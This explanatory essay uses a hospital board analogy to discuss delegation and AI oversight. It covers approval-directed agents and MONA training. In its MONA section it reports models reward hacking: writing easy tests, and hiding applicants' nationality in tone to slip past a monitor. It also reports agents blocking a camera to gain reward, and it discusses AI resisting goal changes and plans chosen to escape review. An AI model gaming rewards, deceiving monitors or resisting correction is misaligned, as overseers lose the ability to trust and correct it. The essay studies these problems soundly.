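A hospital board could rely on implied terms by approving the purpose behind plan D, which is to treat patients sooner without making anyone else's care worse. Striking people off would then be a violation, even though the original sentence permits it. The board has to know its purpose well enough to state it, and the manager has to respect that purpose and understand the hospital.

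The approach is weakest where the purpose itself involves a trade-off. A manager can't tell from the board's sentence how many extra minutes in emergency care would be acceptable in exchange for a hundred knee operations. He can also neglect the purpose if his pay depends on a number. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a result from economics: rewarding easily measured tasks draws effort away from tasks that are hard to measure. This is a reason to pay teachers a fixed salary rather than by test scores. A board that approves the purpose should probably also scrap any bonus for a shorter list, or tie it to the whole hospital's performance.

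Armies call a similar practice *mission command*. It developed from the practices of the nineteenth-century Prussian army and is now part of the doctrine of the United States, Britain and other countries. A commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, sets some limits, and leaves them to decide how. Suppose a captain is ordered to hold a bridge, and the purpose is to keep the enemy from crossing the river. If the enemy starts wading across a mile upstream, a captain who knows that purpose will move there instead of staying at the bridge. But officers learn to interpret each other's orders through years of shared training, which a judge and a new AI system don't have. Commanders also have to accept that some subordinates will choose badly.

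Approving a purpose also shifts power to the executor. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions, which depends on who has the information. The board has formal authority over plan D, but the manager, who knows the rotas, has much of the real authority. In their theory, giving the subordinate more real authority encourages initiative but reduces the superior's control somewhat. Overload and urgency, among other things, affect how much real authority the subordinate has. A board with too many plans to review may keep its formal authority but lose nearly all of its real authority.

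This loss can have benefits. Suppose finding the best way to run the clinics takes effort that sets the manager back 1 point, and he gains 3 points if the board lets him use what he finds. He will make the effort only if the chance that the board overrules him is below two-thirds. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that, on this model, a superior may get better-informed work by staying uninformed, because the manager can then believe a promise not to interfere. A board that demands every detail could therefore end up with worse clinics. The effect is plausible for people, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treat its application to AI as speculative.

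### Is the approval redundant?

If the board trusts the manager with everything the text leaves out, asking for its approval may seem pointless. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a version of this argument to Yudkowsky in a discussion on Arbital. Yudkowsky favoured an AI system that takes limited orders, avoids unnecessary side effects, and describes its plans and their probable consequences so that people can check them. Christiano imagined the same system, except that it would consult a person only occasionally and otherwise act on its prediction of the person's answer.

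Christiano claimed that the changed system would fail catastrophically only if it predicted wrongly or if the original would also have failed. He thought consulting people about every medium-term or long-term decision would soon become impractical. He accepted that early systems would need people for what people still did better, especially reasoning about other people.

Yudkowsky replied that it is probably much easier to build a system that makes a burrito cautiously and reports any large side effects than one that correctly predicts what people would think of burrito-making AI and its long-term effect on society. Someone could reasonably trust the first system to make a burrito and still want to decide for themselves whether it should.

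Yudkowsky's reply seems right for executors that are reliable within a task but don't know everything the judge knows. Suppose the manager's plans are normally worth 7, but one in five clashes with something only the board knows, such as that a ward is about to close, and is worth −20. Without an approval step, the average is 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × (−20) = 1.6. If the board reads only the purpose of each plan and refuses the ones that clash, the average rises to 0.8 × 7 = 5.6.

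If the manager also knew about the closures and cared about them as much as the board does, the board's approval would add nothing to the results. The redundancy objection therefore succeeds to the extent that the executor shares the judge's knowledge and aims. This is a problem when a language model judges plans from another copy of itself, because the judge will probably miss much of what the executor missed unless the two copies receive different information.

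### Approving one action at a time

A judge who doesn't want to trust the executor with the whole purpose could rate each action separately. In 2014, Christiano proposed *approval-directed agents*, in which an agent, Arthur, estimates how highly his overseer, Hugh, would rate each available action after considering it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh doesn't have to be present, because Arthur predicts his rating, which is a modest form of idealized approval applied to one action. If something unforeseen happens, Arthur can estimate Hugh's view of it then, so nobody needs to have described it in advance.

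The ratings have to reflect how bad a mistake would be. In Christiano's example, Arthur is about to drive across a bridge that he thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he thinks Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to every other, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so Arthur crosses. Suppose Hugh instead gives an unnecessary detour 0.999 and keeps 0 for driving onto a bridge that collapses. Crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, but the detour now has about 0.999, so Arthur takes the detour.

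Christiano expected such agents to fail gracefully. An agent with a careless overseer would just do careless work, whereas one with slightly wrong goals may work against its users. On Arbital, he added that even a vague understanding of people is enough to predict that they don't approve of being killed. Ryan Carey, another AI safety researcher, answered that this seems true for the kinds of actions people normally take, but that a system searching more widely for the highest predicted rating could still find an action whose rating it had badly mispredicted. Turner had a similar worry about graders.

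Christiano acknowledged the drawback that the agent has only as much foresight as its user. Suppose the manager wants two emergency nurses to cover Saturday's clinic. The board's rating is useful only if the board considers what will happen in the emergency department that day. Christiano thought overseers could keep up if they had help from other AI systems and could take days over a decision that the agent makes in seconds.

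### Training with approval instead of results

Farquhar and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, turned a similar idea into a training method called *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval* (MONA). In *reinforcement learning*, an AI system tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that lead to high rewards. *Reward hacking* is getting a high reward by doing something the designer wouldn't want. MONA is aimed at hacks that take several steps, none of which is enough by itself.

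Ordinary reinforcement learning favours an action at time t according to

r(t) + r(t+1) + r(t+2) + ...,

the sum of the rewards from then on, often with less weight on later ones. MONA uses

r(t) + A(t),

where A(t) is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The rewards for later steps no longer affect the training of earlier ones.

A dishonest version of plan D would need two steps. First, the manager changes the emergency department's records so that the clock starts when a nurse assesses the patient, not when the patient arrives. He then moves emergency nurses to the clinics. The recorded wait hardly rises and the list gets shorter. If the board rewards him for the year's figures, changing the clock helps him because it lets him move the nurses with little rise in the recorded wait. If the board instead rewards each step only for its immediate result and for how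 useful the board expects it to be, he gains nothing by changing the clock unless the board sees some use in it.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three settings. In the first, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on whether they were thorough. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were easy to pass. Its code then did well on those tests but badly on a hidden set of better ones. With MONA, the model earned lower rewards during training but did better on the hidden tests. Both models received the same step-by-step rewards, and both tried writing easy tests during training.

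In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model scored higher than is possible without knowing the nationality, although a monitor found almost no mention of it. The model had learned to hide the nationality in its tone, describing an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant. With MONA, the model scored about as well as is possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its score.

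In the third setting, Camera Dropbox, an agent on a small grid is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it detects a box going in, so the agent can earn more reward by blocking the camera and pushing in two. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, from the project's released data, that agents given ordinary training did this 91.5% of the time. Agents trained with MONA did it 0% of the time and did the intended task 99.9% of the time.

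These results depend on how the overseer forms its approval. In a variant of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model finish the task after each rewrite, and used the resulting reward as the approval. The model again learned to hide nationality in the tone. The overseer therefore has to rate how promising an action looks beforehand, without using its outcome.

In the safest arrangement that Farquhar and colleagues describe, overseers approve an action if it would help them finish the task themselves. This avoids relying on an unfamiliar executor, but it rules out any action the overseers couldn't follow through on. Farquhar and colleagues expect it will often be better for overseers to predict how useful the action will be if the agent continues the task.

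Good approval may also be hard to obtain. The approval in Camera Dropbox came from a calculation based on an agent that already behaved as intended. Heath replaced this calculation with simple models that learned from examples. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath ran at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most versions only once. An agent that usually fails has little opportunity to cheat, so this experiment can't show whether learned approval is safe.

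MONA doesn't prevent single-step hacks. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. Each step also has to be small enough for the overseer to judge, and the agent may never learn good strategies that the overseer can't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled experts until after the game. They don't recommend MONA for current systems.

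Rating steps separately can also lead to a worse final result. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a mathematical condition for avoiding this: the step ratings must not reverse the ranking of the actions by their final outcomes. A rating based only on the latest information can break this condition by leaving out earlier evidence. For instance, a board that looks only at today's request for a clinic may forget last week's warning about flu. Someone also has to produce the ratings. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), supervising each step clearly helps agents on long tasks, but labelling the steps is too expensive to do for every task.

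### Approval from someone imagined

In 2026, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes returned to Christiano's original idea. He had never believed that Christiano's suggested training methods for building approval-directed agents would produce very powerful systems, but he thought the idea might work without them.

Byrnes drew on the researcher Abram Demski's distinction between an agent that tries to get a high rating from a person in the future and one that evaluates its plans by the person's present standards. Only the first has a reason to deceive or manipulate the person, because a plan to brainwash her gets a low rating by her present standards.

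Byrnes thinks people sometimes work the second way. Suppose Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty, and Alex takes pride in being honest. Alex could win Hugh's praise by tricking Hugh into thinking Alex is honest. But as soon as Alex considers the trick, he imagines what Hugh would think of it, and the plan loses its appeal.

Byrnes sees two obstacles to building an AI system like this. It would consider too many plans for a real person to rate, so it would need a learned substitute for the person, and the substitute could give different answers. The person might also have no opinion about a plan that depends on science nobody has discovered yet. Byrnes says he doesn't know whether the idea leads to safe AI. A reader objected that nothing corrects the imagined approval if it drifts away from what is good. A language model that predicts idealized approval has the same problem, because the idealized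 people can't correct its mistakes about them.

### Starting with small, reversible steps

Real-world results can provide some of that correction. Suppose the four executions are again equally likely, and the board lets the manager carry out plan D at a tenth of full scale, looks at the result, and then either continues or stops. Stopping limits the loss to a tenth of what it would have been.

| How the manager carries out plan D | All at once | A tenth first |
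|---|---|---|
| Extra clinics | +10 | +10 |
| List reordered by urgency | +6 | +6 |
| Patients struck off | −8 | −0.8 |
| Emergency staff moved | −20 | −2 |
| Average | −3 | +3.3 |

Plan D is now better than the reminders, which average 0.5, although nobody has added to its description. The first stage showed the board how the manager made the choices the description left open.

Contracts can work this way too. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe *planned renegotiation*, in which the parties sign an incomplete contract because they expect to know more later. But the first agreement sets the terms on which they bargain over the second. A manager who has already promised his staff Saturday pay will resist a change to the clinics. A very capable AI system might also resist a change to its goals. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite researchers who doubt that it would be easy to design such a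 system not to resist or manipulate changes, but they also cite work suggesting that a system uncertain about its goals would value correction.

The figures in the table assume that harm shows up during the first stage. Let s be the probability that the board fails to notice a bad execution before expanding the plan. The average is then 3.3 − 6.3s, so the reminders are better once s exceeds about 44%. Summer Yue's email agent failed in this way after causing no trouble on a small test inbox.

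The harm must also be reversible. The hospital can put a patient back on the list, but it can't undo a death in an emergency department that was short of nurses for even one shift. Carrying out the plan in a way that leaves the department short of nurses could do far too much harm even at a tenth of the scale.

The executor may also influence the results that the board sees. In the MONA loan experiment, the model learned to cheat again once later results determined its approval. Similarly, if the second stage of plan D depends on recorded emergency waits, the manager has a reason to change how waits are timed during the first. The board should therefore use figures that he neither collects nor defines.

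Armstrong's objection from the 2012 tool AI exchange is harder to answer. If people can stop a plan that is visibly going wrong, a program that searches for successful plans will favour ones that nobody wants to stop until it is too late.

Suppose a program considers 1,000 plans to shorten the waiting list, and the board reviews progress every month. A hundred of the plans work and do no harm. Ten others cancel follow-up appointments for cancer patients, which does damage that nobody notices until the second year. The reviews would stop the other 890. If the program picked at random from the 110 plans that the reviews wouldn't stop, it would pick a harmful one about 9% of the time. But cancelling follow-ups frees a lot of appointments, so those ten plans may shorten the list the most, and a program that looks for the shortest list would then pick one of them every time.

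This is much less likely with a manager who thinks of three plans and wants patients to do well. Training like MONA would also help, because it gives the system no reason to choose its first step to help it pass the fifth review. That protection disappears if someone then generates a thousand complete plans and keeps the one with the best predicted figures. The board could wait two years before expanding any plan, long enough for the missed cancers to show up, but the patients on the list would have to wait too.
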